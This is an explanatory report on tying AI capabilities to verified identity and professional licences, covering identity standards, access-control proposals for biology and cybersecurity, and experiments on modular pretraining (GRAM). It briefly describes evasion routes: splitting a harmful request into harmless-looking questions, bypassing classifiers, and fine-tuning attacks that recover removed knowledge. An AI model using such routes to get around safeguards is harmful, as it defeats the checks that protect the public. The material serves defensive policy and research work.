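# Using state digital identity and professional licences to control access to AI capabilities

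## How a verified identity could unlock an AI capability

A digital identity, or e-ID, is a state-issued or state-recognised means of proving one's identity online. A professional register is the official list of people who may practise a profession, such as medicine, with each person's current status. Some researchers propose using e-IDs and registers to determine what an AI model will do for a given person. A verified physician, biologist or security researcher would then get help that the model refuses to everyone else.

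AI companies have usually given all users the same model with the same refusals. OpenAI has begun to change this in computer security. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), the company now focuses less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities.

### Why the request alone is not enough

A vaccine researcher may need to ask a model which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Someone who wants to alter a virus so that antibodies miss it may ask the same question in the same words, so the wording alone can't be used to tell them apart. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses this example to show why identity matters. Answering such questions is a dual-use capability, meaning one that serves both legitimate work and serious harm.

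A company that judges requests only by their text will sometimes refuse researchers and help attackers. An attacker can also break a plainly harmful request ("how do I make a virus evade the immune system?") into dull technical questions and ask them one at a time. Developers train models to weigh context and run filters that look for signs of bad intent, but the context comes almost entirely from what the user has typed, and anyone can type "I am a doctor". Wybitul suggests using evidence from outside the conversation that is harder to fake, such as an identity check or an official certificate.

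The argument for checking licences applies only to requests that are too risky to answer for everyone but acceptable to answer for a licensed professional. It doesn't apply to explaining how vaccines work, which needs no licence, or to providing a complete plan for a weapon, which no licence would justify.

### One physician, five steps

Dr Brandt, a hypothetical infectious-disease physician, has a hospital patient with a weak immune system who can't clear a virus. She asks an AI model which changes to the virus's surface would stop an antibody drug from binding, and the model declines to answer. In a full system, five things would have to happen before the model would help her.

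The process begins with identity proofing, which checks that an applicant is who she claims to be. A state agency, or a firm working for one, does this. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), part of revision 4 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identity standard, SP 800-63, divides the work into three steps. First, the agency collects Dr Brandt's documents and details (name, date of birth, address, a government number such as the one on her passport) and checks that they identify only one person among everyone it serves. It then confirms that the passport is genuine and that the details match a reliable record. Finally, it confirms that the woman applying is the passport's owner. A good forgery, a stolen document or a synthetic video of her face could defeat the check, and NIST added controls against forged media in this revision.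 Honest people also fail the check. If Dr Brandt has just married and her documents don't match, she will need a "trusted referee", someone trained to settle such cases.

Next, Dr Brandt needs digital credentials that she can carry on her phone. A digital credential is a digitally signed statement about a person that others can check, and the body that signs it is the issuer. She needs one from the state, giving her identity, and one from her medical board, stating that she is a licensed physician. NIST's *Subscriber-Controlled Wallets* describes how a credential gets onto a phone. She logs in to the issuer or goes through a shortened identity check. The wallet app on her phone then supplies a pair of linked keys, a private one that should stay on the phone and a public one that anyone may see, and proves to the issuer that it holds the private key. The issuer puts her details and her public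 key into one statement, signs it with its own key, and sends it to the app. Any later change to the statement makes the signature invalid, and a thief who copies the statement can't use it without the phone's private key.

The licensing board can make a mistake when it matches the state's identity record for the person holding the phone to an entry in its own register. If two physicians share a name, the board may sign a credential for the wrong one. The signature will still be valid, because it proves only that the board issued the credential.

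Dr Brandt now presents her credential to the AI provider. The provider is the relying party, the service that asks for a credential and acts on it. It sends her wallet its own identifier, a list of the facts it wants, why it wants them and a single-use random number. She unlocks the wallet with a PIN or fingerprint, reads the request and agrees. The wallet signs a reply that includes the random number. The provider checks the board's signature on the credential and the wallet's signature on the reply. It also checks that the reply is recent, is meant for this provider and contains the number it sent, so nobody can record the exchange and replay it later. If the credential allows selective disclosure, which means showing one fact without the rest, the provider can learn that she is a physician without learning her home address.

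People can already present digital driving licences this way. *PingOne Verify mobile driver licenses*, documentation from Ping Identity, which sells identity software, describes how a website calls a function built into the browser, the browser shows a menu of wallets, and the user picks one and approves with a face scan or a fingerprint. But several US states built early licence apps that don't follow the common standard, so users of those apps have to photograph a plastic card instead.

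On later visits, the physician only has to log in. Authentication checks at each login that the same person has returned. This guards against theft, but it does little if she gives her nephew her phone and PIN. NIST acknowledges that "very few technical controls" can detect or prevent willing sharing.

The fourth step is to check that the licence is still in force. A credential that the board signed in January still has a valid signature in June, even if the board suspended Dr Brandt in March. The state has no reason to cancel her e-ID, because her identity hasn't changed. The board must therefore revoke its own credential before it expires, and the AI provider has to find out. One way is to issue credentials that last only a week or so and stop renewing them. Another is a status service that the provider can query. NIST requires issuers to have some means of invalidating a credential and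 recommends both of these. It also says a status service must not alert the issuer to where a holder uses her credential, since the board could otherwise compile a record of her visits to the AI provider. A cruder method is for the provider to look up her licence number in the public register. All these methods depend on the board keeping its records up to date, and a provider that checks only at sign-up may go on serving a struck-off physician for years.

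The last step is authorisation, which is deciding what an authenticated person may do. Identity standards do not cover this step. Temoshok and colleagues leave questions of entitlement outside their scope, so the AI provider must decide which credential opens which access tier, a tier being a set of model abilities open only to users who have passed a given check. Wybitul sketches a rule for pathogen biology in which basic knowledge stays open to all, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and material on viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. Under that rule, Dr Brandt's medical licence would give her no extra access, even though she has a patient to treat.

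The provider then has to make the model behave differently for Dr Brandt. It might send her questions to a separate, more permissive model, or keep one model and add a filter that categorises each answer and checks whether her account has permission for that category. The only identity data that has to move at this point is a mark on her account. The filter can mistake a harmless answer for a restricted one, or miss a restricted one. The access tier can also be so broad that it gives a dermatologist advanced virology. Dr Brandt can also copy any answer she receives and share it with anyone.

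### Four things a check may prove

"Verified user" can mean a unique human being, a particular named person, the holder of a licence, or a person with a legitimate purpose. These meanings are easily confused, and a check that establishes one may provide no evidence of the others.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a credential that proves only that its holder is a human being. The issuer gives each person at most one. The holder has a different pseudonym on each online service, and neither the services nor the issuer can link the pseudonyms, even if they pool their records. An AI provider could use such a credential to limit how much each person asks, or to stop a banned user from returning under a new account. The provider could not use it to tell Dr Brandt from a poisoner, because both could hold one.

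A passport check or an ordinary e-ID establishes a user's name. Adler and colleagues point out that Estonia's national card, for instance, doesn't hide which holder is acting. A name is useful to an AI provider mostly after the check is done. Wybitul expects simple identity checks to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators, but doesn't rely on them to show that anyone is competent to handle dangerous material.

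A licence also shows that a board has judged Dr Brandt fit to practise medicine and has not withdrawn that judgement, and it gives her something to lose. A plastic card shows her name and licence together, but in principle she could prove that she holds a licence without giving her name.

A licence is evidence of a user's purpose, though no office certifies purpose itself. Physicians who ask how a virus escapes antibodies are probably more likely to have a patient to treat, and less likely to be planning harm, than anonymous users who ask the same question. This can be wrong about individuals, since a licensed physician may intend harm and a doctoral student without a licence may have an excellent reason to ask. The case for licence-based access therefore depends on how strongly a licence predicts good use, which the quality of the cryptography in the earlier steps does not affect.

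### Assurance levels

Governments use assurance levels to grade how strongly an identity has been checked or a login protected. The US guidelines grade these separately, each on a scale from 1 to 3. The identity assurance level (IAL) describes the initial identity check and the authentication assurance level (AAL) describes the login, so a service can require a moderate identity check with a very strong login. Another scale covers the passing of identity information between services. The EU has a single scale of low, substantial and high. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1502* (2015), a national scheme must normally meet every requirement of a level, for both enrolment and login, to claim it.

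The table compares the scales. The US examples are illustrative. The European examples are schemes that countries have formally notified, as listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Electronic identification schemes notified pursuant to Article 9(1)* (2024). The regulation allows several routes to the two upper EU levels, and the table gives the most direct.

| Level | First check of identity | Login | Example |
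|---|---|---|---|
| US 1 | The service checks core details against reliable records | One factor | An applicant enters her details online and sets a password |
| US 2 | The service collects more evidence and confirms more strictly that it belongs to the applicant | Two different factors | She also submits her passport and a live image of her face, and logs in with a password and a phone |
| US 3 | A trained agent deals with the applicant on site and records a biometric, such as a fingerprint | Two factors, with a key that nobody can copy off its device | She visits an office and receives a security key |
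| EU low | The scheme may assume that the applicant holds a genuine, recognised document | One factor | Italy's SPID, at its lowest level |
| EU substantial | The scheme verifies that she holds the document and checks that it is genuine | Two factors of different kinds | The identity app of the French post office, La Poste |
| EU high | The scheme also compares her face or another physical trait with an official source | Two factors, with protection against copying and highly capable attackers | Germany's national identity card |

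These levels do not cover professional licences. Dr Brandt could hold a German identity card at level high and a board credential that a clerk approved after glancing at a scanned diploma. The provider would then be relying on the clerk's check of the diploma. NIST wrote the US levels for federal agencies, and private firms, including AI companies, may choose whether to adopt them.

### Which steps exist today

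Identity proofing already exists on a national scale, and by December 2024, 25 European countries had notified at least one e-ID scheme. Driving licences can be issued and presented digitally, and some professions have electronic cards. AI companies mostly don't use these systems and instead have private firms check photographs of physical documents.

The licence check exists in part. To sign up for *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, US clinicians need a national provider number and a licence that an outside firm can verify, according to OpenAI's help page for the product. There appears to be no ongoing link to licensing boards that would remove a clinician's access to a tier on the day a board suspends their licence.

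Companies already change what a model will do for vetted users. OpenAI offers approved security specialists a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members who lack the required login device return to standard access. OpenAI approves these users through its own vetting, which includes a government ID check and other signals of trust but does not use a professional register. ChatGPT for Clinicians does depend on a licence, but Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* describes it as a product that helps with documentation, medical research and care consults. No company appears to have built a system that uses a state identity and a current entry in a professional register together to unlock an ability that the model refuses to others because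 it is dangerous.

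## The proposals and the arguments behind them

All the proposals for checking AI users would have the developer consider the person as well as the request. They differ on who should do the checking: the AI company, the user's employer, an independent examiner or the state. None would require both an e-ID and a current entry in a professional register.

### Early versions

Before 2022, developers who worried about misuse mostly argued about which models and code to publish. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, thought this framing too narrow. Once people have a copy of a model, they can alter it and pass it on, and the developer can't take it back. Shevlane proposed that developers keep the model on their own servers and let people use it remotely, allowing some uses and not others.

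A developer can build limits into the model or into the procedure for getting access. To illustrate the second option, Shevlane describes a developer who doesn't want a language model used for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, or leave the model unchanged and refuse access to anyone who wants to use it for diagnosis. Later proposals would instead give doctors access for that purpose. Shevlane does not say what proof users should show, but writes that developers could hand access decisions to other bodies, or that governments could regulate those decisions.

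Banks supplied a model for the missing procedure in know your customer (KYC), the duty or practice of establishing who a customer is before serving them. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require this of companies that rent out the computing power needed to train advanced models. These companies would verify their customers, report high-risk ones and refuse service to those the government named. The scheme was aimed at people who build powerful models, so it would not affect someone typing a question into a finished one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still lists inconsistent customer verification by cloud and compute providers as a gap.

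### Wybitul's content categories

Wybitul's proposal focuses on the user. An AI company would work with experts to sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk rating, then decide which check a user must pass to access each category.

Sorting the knowledge is hard because existing safety rules mostly classify whole organisms and chemicals, while a model gives out information in much smaller pieces. A rule may assign a bacterium to biosafety level 3 out of 4, but experts would have to consider separately how to obtain it, grow it, purify it and run the equipment, and judge how often people use each piece of knowledge for harm. Wybitul takes some encouragement from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose schedules list the ingredients of weapons as well as the weapons. But for some harmful projects, each piece may also be indispensable to ordinary science, so a category that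 blocked attackers would also block students.

Wybitul would use existing services and certificates for the checks. A user could get access to moderate-risk categories through a commercial identity service or ORCID, a system of identifiers for researchers, at a one-off cost of under $2. The biosafety certificate for high-risk categories could be one that governments already issue to people who handle dangerous pathogens.

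By default, the system would refuse requests in what Wybitul calls the grey zone, meaning those that could be harmless or harmful depending on who makes them. The refusal message would state which check users must pass to get access to that category. If the software could not determine whether an answer belonged to a restricted category, the system could let the model write the answer, but log the exchange in more detail and run a further safety review before showing it to the user. Users who repeatedly broke the rules would face tighter limits. The system depends on software being able to recognise the categories, and Wybitul says that nobody has yet tested the suggested methods for this purpose.

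Wybitul's argument is strongest for requests that models refuse today. If a company requires verification only for those requests, no honest user is worse off, because each can still accept the refusal or get verified and receive an answer. Safety is maintained only if the check is strict, since a malicious user who passes it gets an answer the model used to withhold.

The argument is weaker for questions that models now answer for everyone. The company would have to restrict some of these to stop an attacker from collecting a harmful answer in harmless-looking pieces. Honest users would then lose some of the access they have now, and it is unclear how much.

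### The 0.85% estimate

Wybitul argues that they would lose very little, at least in pathogen biology, because even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only an estimated 0.85% of queries.

The figure comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset of 1 million anonymised conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. It groups the conversations by topic and gives each topic's share of the total. Wybitul added up the shares of all topics whose names contained any of 13 fragments, such as "virus", "bacteria", "genet", "neuro" and "infect", but excluded topics with "nutri", "tweet", "agric" or "sexual health" in their names.

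This method is rough and errs in both directions. "Neuro" and "genet" bring in brain science and inherited disease, which mostly have nothing to do with pathogens. But the method misses a question about a virus if the dataset filed it under a topic with a name like "biology homework", and the "agric" rule may remove diseases of crops and livestock. The estimate would be an upper bound on friction, as Wybitul calls it, only if the fragments matched every pathogen question. The dataset also counts conversations, each of which may contain many queries, and covers only the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, so it omits laboratories that reach the model through other products.

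A bigger problem is that 0.85% is an average over everyone, including people who use Claude to write cover letters. Wybitul used a similar method and found that biology of all kinds made up 2.98% of conversations. If the pathogen topics all fall within biology, they make up about 29% of biology conversations. The share must be higher still for people who study pathogens professionally. Suppose a virology group accounts for 10 of every 10,000 conversations, and 8 of those 10 concern viruses. A rule restricting those 8 would affect 0.08% of the company's traffic but 80% of the group's conversations.

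In Wybitul's defence, a researcher has to pass the check only once. A virologist who already holds the right certificate might lose ten minutes, but one who can't get it permanently loses access to every restricted answer. A percentage of queries doesn't distinguish between these two cases. The share of legitimate pathogen researchers who hold an acceptable certificate or could soon get one would be a better measure of the burden, but it can't be inferred from the 0.85% figure.

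Wybitul also notes that existing safety filters wrongly refuse around 0.5% of queries, which suggests that companies may well tolerate friction on this scale. But a pathogen rule mostly affects one profession, whereas a general filter's wrong refusals are spread across many kinds of user.

### Vetting by the AI company

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that AI companies screen customers more like banks do. A company would first decide which uses of a dangerous ability justify access. Applicants would then submit a statement of intended use, as scientists at many institutions do for dual-use research. The company could also ask for a government ID, search for the applicant's name on terrorist lists and in the news, and check the applicant's past queries for a record of safe use. Checking past queries requires no outside authority, but new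 customers don't have any.

The company would keep monitoring customers after giving them access, as banks do when they look for logins from sanctioned countries, sudden jumps in activity and changes in who owns an account. US banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and they have long dealt with customers who spread their money over several days or accounts to avoid being reported. Lawmakers eventually made this splitting a crime. An attacker might similarly break a harmful request into questions that seem harmless, and an AI company could respond by closing the account.

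In one arrangement the paper describes, everyone uses the same model and the company checks a user's permission only when a request reaches a dual-use capability, so most users might never be checked. The paper presents these proposals as options for developers and calls access control in AI an emerging area.

If developers refuse everyone access to AI tools for computer security, defenders may fall behind attackers who use stolen or openly available models. Under a strategy called differential access, developers would instead promote low-risk tools widely, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to all but a few chosen defenders. They would choose organisations partly by how safely they can handle the tool and partly by how much other people depend on them, which is something no licence certifies. A company whose software runs on millions of machines would come before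 a small business, even if both are honest.

The ordinary model would block requests for proof-of-concept exploits, programs that demonstrate a software flaw by taking advantage of it. Independent security researchers, possibly tens of thousands of them, could lift the block by passing an identity check at sign-up and authenticating again whenever they used the advanced features. An outside body could accredit these experts, roughly as a medical board licenses doctors. For the most dangerous abilities, the developer might give no outsider direct access and instead run simulated attacks on a defender's behalf and hand over the findings.

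### Vetting in biology

Most laboratory biologists have no equivalent of a medical licence. Proposals for biology therefore rely heavily on where a person works.

Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats. They sort specialised tools trained on biological data, such as programs that design proteins, into four risk levels. A tool that predicts whether two proteins will stick together would be at level 1. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, and validated with new experiments on what different variants do, would be at level 4.

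The checks become stricter as the risk rises:

| Risk level | To download the full model | To use it on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No check | No check |
| 2 | An identifiable, legitimate user | No check |
| 3 | The user also needs a reason for access | An identifiable, legitimate user |
| 4 | The user also needs a specific project that requires the tool | The user also needs a reason for access |

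Server access gets the lighter check because the developer can still monitor the tool and keep its safeguards in place. Someone who has downloaded the model can remove its safeguards and share it with others.

A user might show that she is identifiable and legitimate by giving an institutional email address or a reasonable explanation of her affiliation. She might show a reason for access by taking a video call or presenting a government ID, and then pointing to publications or conference talks. For a specific project, the developer might read her grant documents and contact a colleague who knows her plans. The suggested checks include a government ID only as an option and do not include a professional licence. Companies that make DNA to order already ask for more evidence when an order resembles a pathogen, often including a biosafety officer's signed approval.

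Carter and Butchello concede that such tests of legitimacy favour well-resourced, established institutions over newer and poorer ones. Another problem is that young scientists have good career reasons to put their models online for anyone to download. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a response by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion and tenure committees, points out that universities reward scientists for publishing code and models openly. It took years to persuade committees to value open software, and most would give little credit for a controlled release. A laboratory that controlled access would also have to pay to keep the service running.

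*Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) gives the employer a larger role. A scientist who wants to use a protein-design tool would apply through her university, hospital or company, which would confirm her identity and purpose and vouch for her. The tool's host would accept applications only from institutions it trusts. It might look for a biosafety committee or a clean compliance record, and demand more for more dangerous tools. It would exclude anyone on US sanctions or terrorist lists or convicted under biological weapons law.

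Vouching is the first of three tiers. In the second, software compares each design with known pathogens and hazardous functions, and a person reviews the matches against the user's stated purpose. A design that looks like a viral protein would make sense from a scientist developing an influenza vaccine, but would need explaining from someone who had signed up to study mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy). The third tier is monitoring for suspicious patterns over months, and a person again decides whether to cut off a user's access.

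If an institution repeatedly vouches for people who misuse the tool, the host can exclude everyone who works there. Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share lists of those they have excluded, so that a banned user can't switch to a competitor. These penalties should make institutions careful about whom they endorse. They could also make a university slow to report a problem, because hundreds of innocent colleagues might lose access.

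People outside large institutions would need a sponsor. A university could vouch for a visiting scholar, and a start-up could find an established partner or pay a vetting firm, an option Feldman and colleagues added in the journal version. They see little reason to give tools that could design pandemic agents to unaffiliated people who do no advanced biological research.

The case for vouching rests on software being poor at recognising dangerous designs. In their February 2026 preprint, Feldman and colleagues wrote that their scheme "shifts governance from content inspection to user verification and monitoring". In the April journal version, they say that it supplements content inspection, and they call output screening "a necessary but insufficient safeguard". They seem to have softened the claim without changing the design much. Both versions describe existing content-based restrictions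 as "fundamentally ill-suited to biology", and both include the screening tier, so the later wording describes the scheme more accurately.

They also rewrote the passage on insiders, and the earlier text is more convincing. The preprint acknowledges that "detecting slow, careful misuse remains challenging". The journal version drops this remark and says that careful misuse has consequences for the user's reputation and access. But only users who are detected face those consequences. Both versions acknowledge that no access control fully solves the insider problem.

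### A licence made for AI

The credentials in these schemes were created for other purposes. A medical licence, for example, doesn't show whether a doctor understands the risks of an AI model. *The AI Driver’s Licence*, a policy proposal posted online, would instead create a licence for using advanced AI. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the requirements, independent organisations would teach and test people online, and local governments would enforce the rules. Getting the licence would require a valid ID and take 5 to 12 hours. It would be cheap, open to everyone, and permanent unless new models required new training. Companies that served unlicensed users would face penalties.

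A licence like this would help people who have a good reason to use a powerful model but belong to no recognised profession. It might also prevent accidents, which is much of what a driving test is for. It would do less to stop deliberate misuse, because an attacker can take an online course too, and may become better at using the model as a result.

The proposal compares its licence with a Swiss firearm licence, which requires a clean criminal record, no perceived threat and a legitimate need. These requirements bear on intent, but the AI licence replaces them with a course, a test and an ID. The choice of issuers could weaken the licence further, because the proposal predicts that the cheapest and most convenient licences will be the most successful. That gives issuers a reason to make the test easy. The proposal's scope is also odd. It would cover AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes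 as high-risk, such as those used in healthcare, transport and law enforcement, but would not obviously cover a general chatbot that could help someone make a weapon.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who verifies | Proof asked | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access (Shevlane) | The developer, or a body it appoints | Left open; the user's purpose matters | Approved uses of a model on the developer's servers |
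| Checks on buyers of computing (Egan and Heim) | The computing provider, under government rules | The customer's identity | Enough computing to train an advanced model |
| Content categories (Wybitul) | The AI company, using existing services and certificates | An ID, or a specialist certificate for riskier material | Answers in one category of knowledge |
| Bank-style vetting (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*) | The AI company | A statement of use, a government ID and a record of safe queries | A model's dual-use capabilities |
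| Differential access | The AI company or an accrediting body | Identity, security practices and importance to others' defence | Advanced abilities in computer security |
| Managed access (Carter and Butchello) | The tool's developer or a hosting platform | Affiliation, then a reason, then a specific project | A biological tool, either on a server or as a download |
| Institutional vouching (Feldman and colleagues) | The user's institution, then the host | The institution's endorsement and a stated purpose | A biological design tool on the host's servers |
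| AI driver's licence (*The AI Driver’s Licence*) | Independent issuers | A course, a test and an ID | Any AI system in the EU's high-risk class |

### What a licence proves

Since a licence can't certify what its holder intends, the argument turns on whether the training and accountability behind it are good enough substitutes.

Defenders of licence checks reply that they deter misuse and leave a record of who asked. A physician who asks under her own name knows that investigators could find her and that she could lose her career as well as her freedom. Feldman and colleagues think this accountability works mainly against lone actors, and they doubt it would stop a government with the money to set up a fake research institute.

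This reply is partly right, but deterrence fails with people who don't expect to be caught or don't care. A trail helps only after something has happened. That may be soon enough for a computer break-in, where a company can close the account and repair the flaw, but it would help little in an epidemic. The trail may also be incomplete, because the provider's records show who asked a question but not who later used the answer in a laboratory.

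Even so, a licence could be useful without proving intent, as long as malicious users are much less likely than honest ones to hold it. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people ask about a dangerous subject and 10 of them mean harm, and that 60% of the honest users but only 1 of the 10 attackers hold the required licence. If the company answers only licence holders, it serves about 60,000 people, one of whom is an attacker. The proportion of attackers among the people served falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 60,000, but the company turns away roughly 40,000 honest people to stop nine attackers.

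Whether that trade-off is justified depends on how much harm one attacker could do with the answer. 40,000 refusals may be well justified if the answer would help start a pandemic, but probably aren't if it would help someone break into an email account. The trade-off also depends on the two percentages, and the second is very hard to measure because few people plan such attacks and researchers can't readily survey those who do.

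An attacker who gets past a licence check is also unlikely to be typical. Licensed experts are better able than most people to act on a dangerous answer, but they need the model less because they already know more and can ask colleagues. A licence check therefore protects most against amateurs, for whom a model's help may make the biggest difference, and least against skilled insiders.

### Licence, employer or individual review

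Dr Brandt, the physician who wanted to know which changes to a virus would defeat an antibody drug, could support her request by showing her state licence, asking her hospital to vouch for her, or explaining the case to a reviewer at the AI company.

The licence is the quickest to check. A computer can check it, every applicant faces the same rule, and a doctor doesn't need her employer's support. But the licence covers the whole of medicine and contains no information about her patient. Most laboratory biologists and security researchers couldn't use this route because they hold no state licence.

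A doctor's hospital knows that her patient exists and that treating him is her job. It can also tell the AI company when she leaves. But hospitals want their staff to have good tools and may approve requests without much thought. A doctor who quarrels with her manager could lose access for reasons unrelated to safety, and one who works alone has no employer to approve her request.

Only the reviewer looks directly at what she wants to do. This is slow and expensive, it depends on the reviewer's judgement, and her patient may not be able to wait. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion piece in The Scientist about DNA orders, complains that deciding who has a legitimate reason "can involve subjective judgment calls" and asks for objective standards that outsiders can audit. One expert whom Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted a person to weigh each applicant's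 circumstances rather than rely on automatic checks. Fixed rules are easier to audit, but they exclude honest people whose careers don't fit the form. A reviewer can make allowances for those people, but a good liar can exploit that discretion.

The three can work together. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program controls physical access to certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Federal law determines which agents the program covers and bars some people outright. The Department of Justice takes part in each individual's security assessment, and the laboratory then decides who may work with which agents. Feldman and colleagues use the program as a model for AI tools. It suggests that a state check and an employer's judgement can coexist, at least for access to physical materials, which are much harder to copy than an AI model's answers.

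### Voluntary or compulsory

Feldman and colleagues think that hosts could begin checking users at once by changing their terms of service, although a company that does so may lose users to one that doesn't. The US government could then add pressure without a new law. Agencies that fund research could require universities to vet the scientists who use biological AI tools, and NIST could write voluntary standards that the industry would probably follow. For the riskiest tools, Feldman and colleagues suggest that a federal body could vet individual researchers after their institutions have done a first evaluation. This part of their scheme comes closest to having the state decide who may use an AI capability, and they expect it to be the hardest to carry out.

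Other proposals can only work if governments impose them. Egan and Heim's scheme needs a government order, and the AI driver's licence needs laws in many countries. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, recent US policy has focused more on checking the customers of DNA manufacturers. The EU now requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents. A developer could meet all of these duties without knowing who its users are.

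The EU also partly exempts openly released models. Even a strict identity law would do little about those, because anyone who has downloaded a model can run it without anyone's permission. Feldman and colleagues would use funding conditions or export controls to keep the most capable biological tools on servers where a host can check users. They expect this to slow the spread of dangerous tools but not prevent it.

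## Experiments on tying a model's abilities to a user's permission

All these proposals assume that an AI provider can act on a verified credential. When Dr Brandt proves that she is a physician, the model must do more for her without doing more for anyone else. Developers have three main ways to arrange this, which differ in cost and in how well they prevent a determined user from bypassing them.

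The simplest method is to train separate models. A developer could leave virology papers out of one model's training data, include them in another's, and send each user to the model that matches her permissions. Users can't extract virology knowledge from a model that never learned it, however they word their prompts. But a developer who wanted to grant or withhold four subjects independently would need 16 models, one for each combination, and training even one leading model is very expensive.

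Building one model with removable modules would be cheaper. The provider would switch on the virology module only for approved users.

The remaining option is to leave all of the model's knowledge in place and use a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads each request and answer, to check whether the user's permissions cover the answer. Anyone who gets past the classifier can then reach that knowledge.

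Since Wybitul suggested all three in 2025, researchers have tested removable modules on small models. Anthropic uses classifiers in its products.

### How GRAM separates subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Normally any batch can change any parameter, so knowledge of a subject such as virology is spread through the whole network.

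GRAM adds four small modules to each layer of the network, alongside a large core. There is one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stands in for a company's private code. When the model trains on a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module make predictions together while the other modules stay off. Training always updates the virology module but updates the core only about half the time, so most of what is specific to virology collects in its module.

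The program adjusts the core on every batch of general text. One time in five, it also switches on a module at random, so that the core learns to work with or without one.

After training, the output of each layer is a sum:

output = core(x) + m₁·virology(x) + m₂·cybersecurity(x) + m₃·nuclear(x) + m₄·Lisp(x)

Each m is 1 if the provider switches that module on and 0 if it doesn't. A single model therefore offers 16 combinations of subjects.

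The choice of how often virology batches may change the core is a trade-off between general performance and separation. In tests on children's stories, letting restricted-topic batches change the core every time improved the model's general performance, but much more of each restricted topic leaked into the core. Never letting them change it gave the cleanest separation but a weaker model.

### What the experiments found

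Roland and colleagues score a new model on each subject by its compute ratio. This is the fraction of its full training that an ordinary model needed to predict the subject as well as the new model does. A ratio of 1 on virology means that the new model matches the fully trained ordinary one, and 0.7 means that it does only as well as the ordinary model did 70% of the way through training. Ideally the ratio would be at least 1 for permitted subjects and 0 for withheld ones.

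They began with a model of 26 million parameters and 2 million synthetic children's stories, with four story topics as the restricted subjects. In one prompt, a strange whirring outside a boy's home wakes him. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien when the "alien encounters" module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

The researchers compared GRAM with three alternatives. Data filtering trains a separate model for each set of permissions. Branching trains a base model on general text and then trains it further on one restricted topic, either in a full copy or in a small removable add-on called a LoRA adapter. Unlearning tries to erase a topic from a finished model. To test whether a topic was really gone, they briefly trained each restricted model on examples of it, as an attacker with a copy of the model might.

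| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Withheld topics | Withheld topics after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Branching, full copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Branching, adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering in every column. Unlearning mostly hid the topics, since a short attack brought them almost all the way back.

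The ratios for withheld topics are high even for the filtered models, which never saw those topics and scored 0.78. Much of what helps a model predict a story about aliens is ordinary English, which it can learn from any story. No method can remove that knowledge of English without damaging the model.

The more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters. Their training text contained about 16 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web pages, code and general scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens on each of the four restricted subjects. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, using the compute needed to train one model instead of five. So did the adapters, which are an older and simpler technique. These results give little reason to prefer GRAM if a developer has well-labelled data and wants to unlock one subject per user.

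GRAM's advantage appeared in two harder situations. The first was switching on several subjects at once, as a provider would for someone approved in both virology and cybersecurity. GRAM's performance held steady, while the adapters interfered with one another. The second was incomplete labelling, which matters because nobody has labelled all of a real training collection by subject. When Roland and colleagues removed half the labels, GRAM's ratio on withheld subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Those two methods treat an unlabelled virology paper as general text, so the core learns from it. GRAM seems to draw much of that material into the virology module anyway, though the reason is still uncertain. Its general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99 for the other two methods.

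### From 5 billion parameters to a commercial model

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with virology permitted and the other subjects withheld. As the models grew, they fell further behind the ordinary model on the withheld subjects and stayed close to it on everything else. This is encouraging because a method that worked only in tiny models would be useless to an AI company.

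The trend is less certain for the largest models, because there was only one training run at 2 billion parameters and one at 5 billion. The largest GRAM model also did unexpectedly well on virology, probably because the team had changed a training procedure without adjusting a related setting, and the published graph includes their guess at the proper value. The improvement in resistance to attack was partly a result of the test's design, because the attacker always had about half a million tokens to train on. That is roughly a fifth of what the smallest model had seen on each subject, but only about 0.2% of what the largest had seen. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could recover part of a missing subject, even from a filtered model.

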